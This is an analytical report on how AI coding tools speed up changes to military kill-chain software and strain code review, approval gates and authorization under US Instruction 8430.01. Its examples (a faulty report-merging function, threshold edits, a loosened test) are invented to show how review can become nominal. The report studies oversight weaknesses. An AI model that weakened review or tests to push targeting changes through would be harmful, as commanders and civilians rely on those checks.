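# Institutional control of AI-accelerated software change in military kill chains

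## Kill chains, software changes and the institutions that approve them

A kill chain is the series of steps by which an armed force detects and confirms a target, strikes it and assesses the result. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* lists the six steps in US doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use this sequence for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear at short notice. Software now does part of the work at most of these steps, and armed forces change that software while units are training or fighting with it. In this report, a software change is any alteration to a fielded system that changes what it does, whether in its code, settings, data routes, AI models or the instructions given to those models.

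Several institutions have a say in such changes, including contractors, programme offices, network security officials, testers and military commands. Most public evidence about how they work is American. The US Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War, which appears on its newer policies, including Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026).

### An invented artillery mission

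The mission below is invented, down to its numbers, though each step has a counterpart in systems that US forces have used or tested.

A small drone films a six-wheeled truck beside a barn and sends the video to a division's command post. A recognition model there labels the truck a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.74 out of 1. The system is set to show an analyst anything that scores above 0.70, so the analyst sees the truck. The US Army is working on such models for drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, engineers train them on imagery from many environments to pick out camouflaged vehicles.

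The analyst watches the video, agrees with the label and confirms the target. Soldiers call this positive identification. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy places positive identification in the "fix" step when a target appears at short notice. Meanwhile, software checks the truck's position against the no-strike list and finds no listed place or person nearby. Forces must not attack anything on that list without special clearance.

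Next, software compares the truck with the available weapons and proposes a howitzer 12 kilometres away. Software for this step predates the current interest in AI. The Army's artillery control system, AFATDS, began in the mid-1980s as a rules-based program for analysing targets and assigning fire missions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control*. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes how the 4th Infantry Division handles a target without newer tools. A strike cell vets the target by hand, a second cell manages the airspace and picks the type of weapon, a third picks the artillery unit, and a fire direction cell passes the data to the gun.

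The division commander sees a card on a screen with a still image, the label, a map, the proposed gun, the distance to the nearest protected site, and a short summary that a language model has written from intelligence reports. The commander approves the strike, a human decision called target approval. Software then sends the order to the gun. Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that US forces use to manage targets, already automates this step once a human has approved the strike (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The gun fires, the drone returns, software sets the before and after images side by side, and the analyst records the truck as destroyed.

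Something close to this happened at Fort Liberty in North Carolina in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. At the African Lion exercise in Morocco in 2026, an officer told CBS News that a decision that took three minutes might have taken two or three hours five years earlier (*AI warfare is here*, 2026). Not every unit works this way. In War on the Rocks, a soldier from the 82nd Airborne Division's 1st Brigade describes junior paratroopers who watched drone video, copied grid references into notebooks and read them out over the radio. The brigade's soldiers spent about 3,500 hours on integration and testing, and its kill chain was still only partly digital.

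### Five kinds of software change

If someone changes the software before the next mission, the change can affect which targets reach the commander and the information on the card about them. The commander's formal authority stays the same, and no gun fires without approval.

The first kind of change is new code. For example, a developer rewrites the function that merges duplicate reports so that two detections within 100 metres of each other become one. Two trucks stand 80 metres apart with the barn between them, and the new code combines them into a single target at the midpoint, on the barn. The card looks as tidy as before. Small faults of this sort are common. During the preparations that Breaking Defense covered, soldiers spent over two hours troubleshooting the older artillery system because of a problem with how it counts days.

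Changing a configuration does not require a programmer. If an administrator raises the display threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, analysts no longer see the truck that scored 0.74, so it is dropped without anyone deciding to reject it. If the threshold drops to 0.60, analysts receive many more trucks and have less time for each. Settings also affect which weapon the software proposes. The Army program SHOT, which Breaking Defense described in another report, matches weapons to targets partly by priorities that humans set, so changing those priorities can change the match. Users may also rearrange the order of work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the ability to redesign workflows, for instance to run steps in parallel, among the defining functions of such systems. In the invented mission, a unit could let the software propose a gun while the analyst was still studying the video.

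New data routes are harder to see from the command post. Suppose the no-strike list now arrives through a server that refreshes once a day instead of once an hour. If the barn became a clinic this morning and was added to the list, the card could still show no protected site. Routes matter more as units pool their data. An officer of the 4th Infantry Division said the commanding general makes decisions using information from many sources in a shared data layer open to every echelon (Osborn, 2026, *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*). A bad feed into that layer could mislead every echelon at once. Operators in the 82nd Airborne brigade had to check and correct targeting data by hand because systems translated it badly.

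Suppose a new recognition model then replaces the old one. It makes fewer mistakes overall on the developer's test images but does worse on crane trucks, which are civilian vehicles. Its training set held few of them, and it scores them at 0.85 as rocket launchers. Field conditions also affect performance. Soldiers interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) said that an algorithm's performance fell when the weather shifted, and that they worked with developers to improve it.

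Finally, someone may change only the instructions to a model. Suppose the language model that writes the summary had been instructed to always include any reason for doubt. An administrator hears that commanders want shorter cards and tells it to write one sentence. The summary then omits the analyst's remark about a possible crane arm. The edit took a minute, and the code, settings, data and model stayed the same. Language models are already used close to this work. Military and industry sources told CBS News that Maven's interface in Morocco relied on Claude, Anthropic's model, to let operators ask questions about battlefield data in plain English.

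The five examples all show changes that introduce faults, because a fault is easier to see than an improvement. Forces also use the same kinds of change to repair a bad threshold or a stale feed, so a control that only slowed every change down would keep old faults in place as well as keep new ones out.

### Who can stop a change

The developer, usually an engineer at a contractor, writes the change and can withhold it. Under Instruction 8430.01, developers remain accountable for code even when AI generated it. The programme manager runs the contract, budget and schedule, and can hold back a release, which is one identified version of the software that units put into use as a whole. Programme managers now make that decision often. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, describes joint government and industry teams that deliver working software in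 repeated small steps.

An authorizing official accepts the security risk of running a system on a military network, and can refuse or withdraw permission to run it. This power is limited to security risk. The official can block a change that opens the network to intruders, but a function that treats two trucks as one may pass every security check.

Independent testers work outside the developer's and the programme manager's chain of command. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of designated programmes and reports on it independently. The office acts mainly through its reports. It can find that a system does not work for its users, but others usually decide whether to field the system anyway. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that troops can trust a system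 more when professionals with no stake in it have tried hard to break it. Both men held the director's post before the Pentagon sharply cut the office, so they know what it used to catch, but they are hardly neutral about its worth.

Commanders can refuse any target, and they and their staffs can stop using a tool. Probasco reports that operators deliberately disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. But commanders may not have the authority to approve changes to their software. The brigade described in War on the Rocks found that different authorities approved connections for different systems, that even minor data-routing adjustments took weeks, and that some questions went up to department-level offices while the unit was in a combat zone. The article argues that division commanders should hold that authority, but accepts that the existing controls protect networks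 and reduce the risk of error as data moves towards a strike. It acknowledges that this is one brigade's experience, but the case shows that a commander may be responsible for the decision to fire while having little say over the software that shaped it.

A legal adviser tells the commander whether a proposed strike complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The adviser can object or ask for more evidence, but the commander decides. Much of this advice depends on the same card. A reservation to the NATO doctrine points out that a strike on an entry in the no-strike list could break the law or only breach policy, depending on why the entry is there. If a new data route drops the field that records the reason, the adviser loses the information needed to tell which it would be.

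### Code review and target approval

Official assurances about AI in targeting usually concern the decision to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). In *AI on the Frontline*, an Army video about a field artillery brigade, Blanco (2026) similarly assures viewers that a soldier always makes the final decision. Both assurances are about target approval and leave open whether anyone examined the software that put the target on the screen.

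That examination is code review, in which a person, sometimes with automated help, inspects a software change before the programme accepts it. Instruction 8430.01 refers to this review when it requires human approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. A code reviewer examines one change at a time, but each may affect thousands of later targets, so the single target a commander examines may reflect many earlier changes.

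The code reviewer and the commander cannot do each other's jobs. A reviewer who tries the merging function on two nearby trucks will see the midpoint error at once, but the commander has a plausible card and no second truck to compare it with. The reviewer, however, cannot know that the vehicle by the barn is a crane truck. "A human in the loop" may therefore describe either review, and a force can have one without the other. Changes to thresholds, data routes and model instructions may never reach a code reviewer, because nobody files them as code.

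### Robust control, nominal control and the pace of releases

Control is robust when it demonstrably stops, corrects or reverses bad changes at the actual pace of change. It is nominal when people carry out and record its steps but the steps do not affect what units field or fire. In the barn example, under robust control, reviewers send the merging function back to its developer or, if they miss the fault, the programme returns every unit to the earlier release before the next mission. Under nominal control, reviewers approve the function without reading it, the record shows their approval with a name and a time, and the function is released. When a change happens to be sound, both kinds of control produce the same records, so a programme whose reviewers approve everything may have excellent developers or reviewers who do not read the changes.

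The operators who switched off failing algorithms came close to providing robust control themselves. Probasco's account is based on interviews and does not include a count of the failures they missed. The operators were also reacting to failures they could see, whereas if an algorithm failed to detect a truck, nothing on the screen would alert them.

Much of the public evidence on such systems comes from field exercises, which differ from formal operational tests. An exercise trains a unit, and the Army increasingly uses exercises to develop software as well, with company engineers working beside the soldiers to collect complaints and make fixes. In a formal operational test, evaluators independent of the developer decide in advance what to measure, run planned scenarios with representative users and report what happened. Mobility Engineering's *Artillery Soldiers Test Updates to Advanced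 High-Tech Targeting Systems* describes a test of artillery software with some of these elements. It had a test officer who planned the vignettes and an instrumentation specialist to feed the system simulated traffic.

In September 2025, an Army division fired a howitzer in the first exercise for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new battlefield software and network. The division used a beta version and fired earlier than planned because the software and crews were ready. Its commander told Breaking Defense that no single criterion defined success or failure, and officials described the event as validating the system, not stressing it. This is a reasonable way to begin development, but it provides weak evidence about control, because hitting one known target reveals little about which targets a faulty release would have hidden or misplaced. The terminology blurs the difference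 between developing a system and testing control over it. For example, Probasco writes that the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven served as operational tests within its development cycle.

That 90-day cycle kept pace with the corps's exercises and left time between releases to notice and debate problems. Schmidt and Guertin now write of updates in hours, days or weeks, and of a widening gap between fielding and testing. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a separate concern about the speed of individual strikes from a Washington hearing in September 2026. But even a commander who took an hour over every target could still be choosing from a list that the previous day's release had distorted. The people with power over software changes also face time pressure, and the question is whether their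 controls still change outcomes when releases arrive in days.

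## How AI coding tools raise the rate of change and the load on code review

AI coding tools have made writing a software change much faster, but people still read code about as fast as before. The best measurements of this mismatch come from commercial and open-source software, where companies and hosting platforms record who wrote, reviewed and accepted each change.

### One change, by hand and with an agent

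Suppose soldiers complain that one truck appears twice on the commander's screen because two drones reported it. They ask for software that combines duplicate reports, the request that led to the faulty merging function in the barn example. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual route for such a request. Someone records it as an issue, developers discuss what the software should do, and one of them takes the job. That developer works on a separate branch of the code, saves the work in labelled bundles called commits, and then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to examine the changes. The colleagues read the code, ask for corrections and merge it into the main version. Later the team packages merged changes into a release.

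When people do all of this by hand, writing the code takes most of the time. In a hypothetical but typical case, the team spends an hour agreeing on what counts as a duplicate, a developer spends two days on the code and its tests, the pull request waits half a day, and a colleague reviews it for an hour. A coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, edit files and run tests, might cut the two days to 20 minutes. The team would still have to agree on what counts as a duplicate, wait for a free colleague and spend an hour on the review.

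The discussion may matter more when an agent writes the code. If nobody tells the agent how close two reports must be to be merged, it has to pick a distance, and 100 metres looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how closely trucks park. The agent can write the tests too. It might test that reports 10 metres apart merge and that reports 500 metres apart do not. Both tests pass, but neither covers two trucks parked on either side of a barn. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI-written tests often run and pass but are weaker at detecting faults than tests that people write. A reviewer who trusts the passing tests is partly trusting the agent's guess about what could go wrong.

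### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

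Reviewers had to handle all of that rise, but AI may not have caused all of it. Everyone faced the same target, and some developers were more productive to begin with. To account for this, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This gave a smaller effect, with output about 1.46 times as high at the level of AI use in April 2026. Output jumped by around 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase built up over months. The estimate could still be off because developers chose when to start, and two stricter statistical methods gave lower and less certain figures for the average effect.

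Across the company, pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers wrote comments on about 39% of all pull requests at the start and about 21% by the end, while the share they approved without comment held steady at around half.

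Work piled up at human review. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, and its average speed recovered. Changes that got a commented human review stayed slow. In 2026, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more from first commit to merge, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

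Other organisations have kept more of their human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that share held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Still, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds of pull request. Review can be much less common in open-source projects. In the sample behind *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. A contractor with a firm review rule would probably look more like the 224 organisations, though its reviewers could still approve changes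 with little scrutiny.

### Flat revert rates

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly, though a surge in bad code should have raised it. The share that developers merged stayed nearly flat. In the week after merging AI-labelled work, authors opened bug fixes 5.3 percentage points more often than they did after other work, but they also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so the increase in activity was general and not noticeably concentrated in repairs. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality that breaks a product and requires fixes within days.

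The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about review. If the developers' code had always been sound and reviewers had never caught much, the company could have dropped review without any rise in reverts. The rate would also stay flat if AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or if more faults got through and nobody noticed them. The company's figures fit all three explanations. The merge rate is even less informative because lenient reviewers merge more, as He and colleagues point out.

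The number of faulty changes can also grow while the rate stays flat, and it is the number that affects a unit in the field. If developers have to undo 2% of 1,000 changes, 20 changes are faulty. At 3.1 times the volume and the same rate, 62 are faulty. At the company, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so the proportion of reverts fell even though their number increased.

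A revert also depends on someone noticing a fault and tracing it to a particular change. Customers of a business software company complain when a page stops loading, but nobody would report the misplaced target on the barn or the truck below the display threshold. A flat revert rate would therefore be less reassuring in targeting software than it was at this company.

### Far more code, slightly more releases

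Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, and combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared the two over the 30 weeks after adoption. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task alone. The table shows the tools' combined effect.

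| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step towards software that people can use. The economists attribute this to the human work between the steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At zero, a team would need the two in fixed proportions. At 0.25, a huge surplus of code makes up for very little missing review, and even unlimited code would raise final output only by a finite amount.

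Part of the drop may occur simply because agents often write long-winded code, which raises the line count without adding anything useful. The study covers only public projects and barely measures quality. The figure of 30% more releases leaves out agents that work alone, because the researchers could not isolate their effect on releases. It also comes from the minority of developers who had already published releases before adopting AI. Most of the agent users adopted in 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about the stronger models of 2026.

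If the figures for pull requests and releases described the same developers, each release would now contain about 1.9 times as many pull requests as before. A unit would then get slightly more frequent updates, each with many more changes. More changes can interact within one release, and it takes longer to find the change that caused a problem.

On GitHub, human work limited the number of releases. The company that He and colleagues studied faced the same limit but let more changes through by giving each one less human attention. A programme office under pressure to field software quickly could do the same without deciding to weaken review.

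METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in a trial with data from February to June 2025. METR (2026) has since described a second trial with newer tools, but considers it unreliable because many developers declined to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small. Their refusal also suggests that it would be hard to take these tools away.

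### A week of review

Suppose a team's reviewers have 40 hours a week between them and spend one hour on each change. At 30 changes a week, they have ten hours to spare. If arrivals rise to 2.09 times that level, the team receives 62.7 changes a week. Reviewers who still spend an hour on each will finish 40, so the backlog will grow by 22.7 every week. After ten weeks it will hold 227 changes, or nearly six weeks of work. The team can avoid the backlog by cutting each review to about 38 minutes.

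This team can absorb a rise of one third, to 40 arrivals, before exceeding its review capacity. The 12% jump when developers first use AI would bring arrivals to only 33.6, but the cautious estimate of 1.46 times would bring them to 43.8, which is more than the team can review.

The changes also got bigger, with the median pull request at the company growing from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who once had an hour for 35 lines, or about 1.7 minutes per line, now has 38 minutes for 61 lines, or about 0.6 minutes per line. Lines are a crude measure, since ten lines of targeting logic can need more thought than a hundred lines of screen layout, but here both the number and the size of changes increase the load.

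The team could also review 40 changes properly and accept the other 22.7 without review, so that 64% were reviewed. The company's actual share was close to that, at 68%, although its reviewers also commented less on the changes they did review.

### More reviewers, risk tiers and smaller changes

To keep spending a full hour on each change, the team needs 62.7 hours of review a week, 57% more than it has. The company came close to that increase, with 50% more reviewers, but its total volume of changes had tripled. At those rates, the team in the example would have 60 hours to review 93 changes, or about 39 minutes per change. Every new developer who reviews code also submits more of it with an agent. New reviewers of a targeting system also need to know something about targeting. A good programmer who doesn't know how trucks are spaced in a column may see no problem with merging reports 100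 metres apart.

With risk tiers, reviewers give more time to the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. If 20 of the 62.7 changes are dangerous and get a full hour each, the other 42.7 share the remaining 20 hours, or about 28 minutes each. The Pentagon's rule that a person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions creates such a tier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a version where AI reviews every change and a designated person decides which ones people should read.

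Review tiers only work if someone sorts the changes correctly before anyone has read them closely. The US Department of Defense's developer guide, *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, lists repetitive code such as data mapping among the low- and moderate-risk uses of AI. That is sensible for a payroll system, but in a kill chain data mapping carries a target's coordinates from one system to another. The 82nd Airborne operators who corrected targeting data by hand were dealing with faults in that kind of work. An edit to the display threshold belongs in the top tier too, even though it changes only one number. A programme would do better to sort changes by how they could affect a target than by the type of code they contain.

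Smaller changes are easier to read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite earlier research in which larger changes attracted a lower proportion of useful comments, and their own tests show that AI reviewers also miss more bugs in large, mixed changes. But splitting one change into three puts three items in the review queue instead of one, and a fault may lie in how the three work together. For example, one developer could increase the distance within which reports are merged while another makes the map show only the midpoint of the merged reports, and each change would look harmless to its reviewer.

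### AI reviewers and the people who read their comments

The remaining remedy is to have AI screen changes first, and the recent evidence about this remedy is the strongest. Yang and colleagues asked whether a company could run a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews code with almost no human supervision. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code. Each contained a bug that developers later confirmed. AI reviewers examined the code as it stood before the fix and were given no hint that it contained a bug.

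The best AI reviewer, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases. A model released about five months earlier did so in 47.7%. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The 64.2% figure is the better argument for AI review, because the original human reviewers had missed all of those bugs.

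Results on private code were up to 25.5% worse, partly because finding those bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. Military code is private too, and a targeting system depends on facts about weapons, units and terrain that may not appear in the code. The benchmark also counts hits without penalising false alarms. It includes only bugs that someone eventually found, so the detection rate across all faults could be lower if some are never found.

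Small experiments show how much unwritten knowledge matters. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewed short functions that each contained one planted bug. Some of the bugs broke a professional convention that a reader could not infer from the code, such as when an aircraft is due for maintenance. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. One function estimated interest rates by the wrong method, and in all five runs the AI reviewer objected to something else and declared the calculation correct. Detection rates varied just as widely when other families of models reviewed the code. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but the barn fault is of the same kind. If the original request had stated a safe distance, a human or AI reviewer could have checked the code against it.

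If one in ten of the 62.7 weekly changes were faulty and people read only the changes the AI flagged, a detection rate of 71.9% would let through about 1.8 faulty changes a week that no person had read. The flagged changes would still take time, because somebody has to work out which warnings are real. *Vibe Coding* concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at telling which of its findings are genuine. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, reported that his project had fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools had pointed out, but said people still had to filter and assess the findings.

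Reviewers may also look only where the AI points. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which AI-written reviews shifted expert developers' attention and helped them find more minor problems. The experts found no more of the serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. The AI influenced what they worked on, which is milder than blind deference. Developers may like the help anyway. In a trial at WirelessCar Sweden, which *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes, they generally preferred to start from an AI review, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference is not evidence of how many faults they caught.

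Recent experiments measure AI reviewers more thoroughly than they measure people reading AI-written code. *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026), an essay by an AI specialist at NATO's communications agency, reports an older result on human reviewers. Thirty professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known security flaws and found 33% of them on average. One in five found none, and nobody found all seven. This rate isn't directly comparable with the AI's 71.9%, since the bugs and tasks were different, but it does show that a human reviewer's approval is a weak guarantee that security flaws have been caught.

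Sandelin adds that telling reviewers to focus on security improved detection eightfold. That gain must refer to a baseline other than the 33%, because eight times 33% exceeds 100%. Still, it suggests that detection depends heavily on what reviewers look for. In a targeting system, they also need to look for functional bugs, such as the midpoint on the barn, where code runs but does the wrong thing. Functional bugs are among the types reported most often in the studies that *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) brings together.

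A programme could ask reviewers to read a change and form their own view before they see the AI's comments. This would take time the team may not have. Planting known faults among real changes would show whether the practice catches enough faults to justify that time.

### Evidence from the armed forces

*The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026) describes a pilot programme in which the US Army has let a few hundred soldiers and civilians use coding agents. Over two weekends, with less than 20 hours of his own attention, Green built a tool that helps AI agents search about 60,000 pages of acquisition law and policy. It took 9,500 lines of new code and about $1,700 in model fees. A standard government cost model put the same job at 6,000 to 7,000 hours of engineering, though a real team might have been faster. Split into changes of 61 lines, the median at the company with the doubling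 target, his code would make about 156 pull requests. If each took an hour to review, they would occupy one full-time reviewer for almost four weeks.

Green's tool is for office work, but a second example, from MeriTalk, concerns cyber work. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that his team built an AI agent in a tent at Fort Campbell alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, and that it cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The figure is his own, and it measures how long the soldiers' task takes. It does not measure how quickly developers changed code or how well anyone reviewed it. Hetrick also said that his task force embeds with units and builds tools on several platforms, including Maven Smart System. The same approach could therefore reach targeting software, although his examples were the cyber workflow and a reporting tool for the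 football World Cup.

The DoD guide, which covers defence software in general, describes fully autonomous coding agents as not yet ready for mission-critical use. It advises teams to treat AI output like a pull request from a junior developer, and says developers will probably spend more of their time reviewing. This is sound advice for a team with enough reviewers, but 9,500 lines in two weekends is more code than a junior developer normally submits.

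Sandelin argues that nobody can enforce an outright ban on AI-written code, which would otherwise avoid the problem. He imagines a defence ministry buying a command-and-control system from a vendor whose developers use AI tools, as do the volunteers who maintain the open-source packages the system depends on. Nobody records which lines came from a model, and the finished code carries no mark of its origin. He thinks a ban on a ministry's own developers would also fail, because those who ignore it finish more work and earn praise for it. They stop telling anyone that they use AI, and the organisation loses the chance to check what they produce.

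The evidence supports most of Sandelin's argument. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, based on public code from about 160,000 developers. Even a company with detailed logs can lose track of which code AI wrote. A study by He and colleagues found 113 developers whose logs showed no AI use, yet 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request with the company's own AI label. But Sandelin goes too far when he says that code reveals nothing about its origin, because Daniotti and colleagues made their estimate with a classifier trained to recognise AI-written functions. A ministry could use such a classifier to estimate roughly how much of a supplier's code came from AI, but the result would be weak grounds for accusing a developer of using AI to write a particular function.

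Of these military examples, only Sandelin's hypothetical scenario concerns command-and-control software. None of them measures how many changes a kill-chain programme makes or how closely anyone reads them, so the commercial figures remain the best guide to what could happen there, though they may not apply equally to every system. At the company, developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more in code projects begun since 2022 and about 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The Army's artillery control system dates from the 1980s, so its reviewers may see a modest rise in load at first. The load is likely to grow fastest in newly written software such as NGC2.

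## Approval gates before software reaches operational use

An approval gate is a point that a software change cannot pass until a named person or an automated check approves it. US programmes place several between a developer and a command post. The Pentagon is now speeding them up, partly with AI.

### One correction, five gates

Suppose a programme discovers the barn fault, in which new code merged two trucks into one target at the midpoint between them. A developer has a coding agent write a correction that merges reports only if their positions are within 20 metres of each other and the drones made them within the same minute. The division's screens will keep showing some targets in the wrong place until the division receives the correction.

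Automated code checks take minutes to build the new version, run its tests and scan it for known security weaknesses. Someone has added a test with two trucks 80 metres apart, so the old fault cannot return unnoticed. But the checks cover only cases someone thought to include. No test covers a single truck that drives 50 metres between two reports. The old rule correctly merged those reports, but the new one shows two trucks.

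A colleague then reviews the code and may think of the moving truck if they have watched a lot of drone video. If nobody has thought of it by then, the later gates are unlikely to catch it.

Next the programme assembles its security evidence. Under the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, all software on the department's networks needs machine-readable evidence of what components it contains, how its developers built it and how secure it is. This evidence can expose a tampered component or a known weakness, but it would not show whether the merging distance was 20 metres or 100.

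The authorizing official then uses this evidence to grant or refuse an authorization to operate, the gate with the worst reputation for delay. A single authorization can take twelve to eighteen months, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it can take up to two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Both figures seem to describe whole systems. A small correction to an already authorized system should take far less time, but it doesn't always. In *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026), an Army captain said that a one-line change held up a COVID contact-tracing app in a six-month security review in 2021.

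The last gate is the fielding decision, when someone chooses whether and when units receive the release. Instruction 8430.01 calls for formal evidence to support fielding decisions but does not name the person who makes them. This is the only gate after code review where anyone is likely to weigh the moving truck against the barn, and they can do so only if someone has described both.

### Approving the pipeline instead of each release

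Under periodic authorization, an official judges one version of a system and approves it for a fixed period. Under continuous authorization, the official instead judges the pipeline (the automated tools that build, test and deliver the software) and the monitoring of the system while it runs. A release that comes through the approved pipeline with acceptable results can go into use without a new approval. The official watches the monitoring data and can withdraw permission if the risk grows.

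With continuous authorization, the official approves the pipeline once and then supervises it, instead of signing off on each release. A team that releases software every week would otherwise need 52 signatures a year, and would get only one if each authorization took twelve months. Continuous authorization can make a gate stronger as well as faster, because once the test with two trucks 80 metres apart is in the pipeline, it runs on every later release. An official with 52 evidence packages to read might skim most of them.

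Omissions also carry over to every later release. If the pipeline has no test for a moving truck, none of the 52 releases will be tested on one. The tests are software too, so a developer tired of a failing test can loosen it. The Department of War requires its components, including the military services and combatant commands, to treat pipelines as critical infrastructure and include them in adversarial security testing. Those rules protect well against intruders, but a programme would need a separate approval for changes to the checks to guard against a developer with proper access weakening them.

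Monitoring also focuses on security rather than targeting errors. US Cyber Command specifies the security data that pipelines and cloud services must supply, which helps officials spot intrusions and new vulnerabilities. This monitoring would not trigger an alarm if the software wrongly displayed a target on a barn roof. Some changes also bypass the pipeline, such as when an administrator raises the display threshold on the running system.

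Continuous authorization goes together with reciprocity, which means that one official accepts evidence another organisation has already produced. Instruction 8430.01 directs officials to do this to avoid repeating assessments. Congress has written both practices into law, though *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes reciprocity as still largely aspirational. Reciprocity makes good sense for security, because a known weakness in a component is the same weakness on every network. It is less helpful for function, because a merging distance that suits trucks on open desert roads could be wrong in a village.

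### The approval rules in Instruction 8430.01

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved the instruction on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. It applies to software throughout its life, including software in national security systems, regardless of the programme's cost. Its purpose is speed as much as control. The opening lines refer to maximising lethality in an era of software-defined warfare, and one provision directs teams to "relentlessly identify and remove friction" from software delivery.

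The Department of War classes AI-written code as "unverified input". Reviewers must examine it for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs before it enters the codebase. They use the same process as for human-written code, or a similar one. AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions also require human approval.

Human approval is therefore compulsory only for that last group. The wider rule requires explicit review but does not require a person to do it, so a programme could plausibly let an AI review AI-written code that the programme considers non-critical. The human approval requirement also depends on who wrote the change. A human must approve a coding agent's rewrite of the merging function, but the rule does not apply if a developer types the same lines by hand. Even companies with detailed logs have lost track of which code AI wrote, so a programme that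 tried to apply the rule exactly would often be guessing. The instruction sets only a minimum, so a programme could require human approval for every safety-critical change, which would be simpler.

According to the instruction's principles for modern software, testing, scanning and deployment should be "continuous activities, not final gates". Teams should look for problems with every code change instead of waiting for a big inspection at the end, which is generally a better way to find them. Some gates remain, because the same document makes security evidence a condition for operating software at all. But the instruction contains no test for telling useful "friction", such as a reviewer holding a release for a day to ask about moving trucks, from needless friction, such as a form that nobody reads.

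It also directs components to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level" and verify the results through automated evidence. A small team that knows the merging function can judge a correction better than a distant headquarters. But that team usually has a deadline, and may have written the automated checks that verify its decisions.

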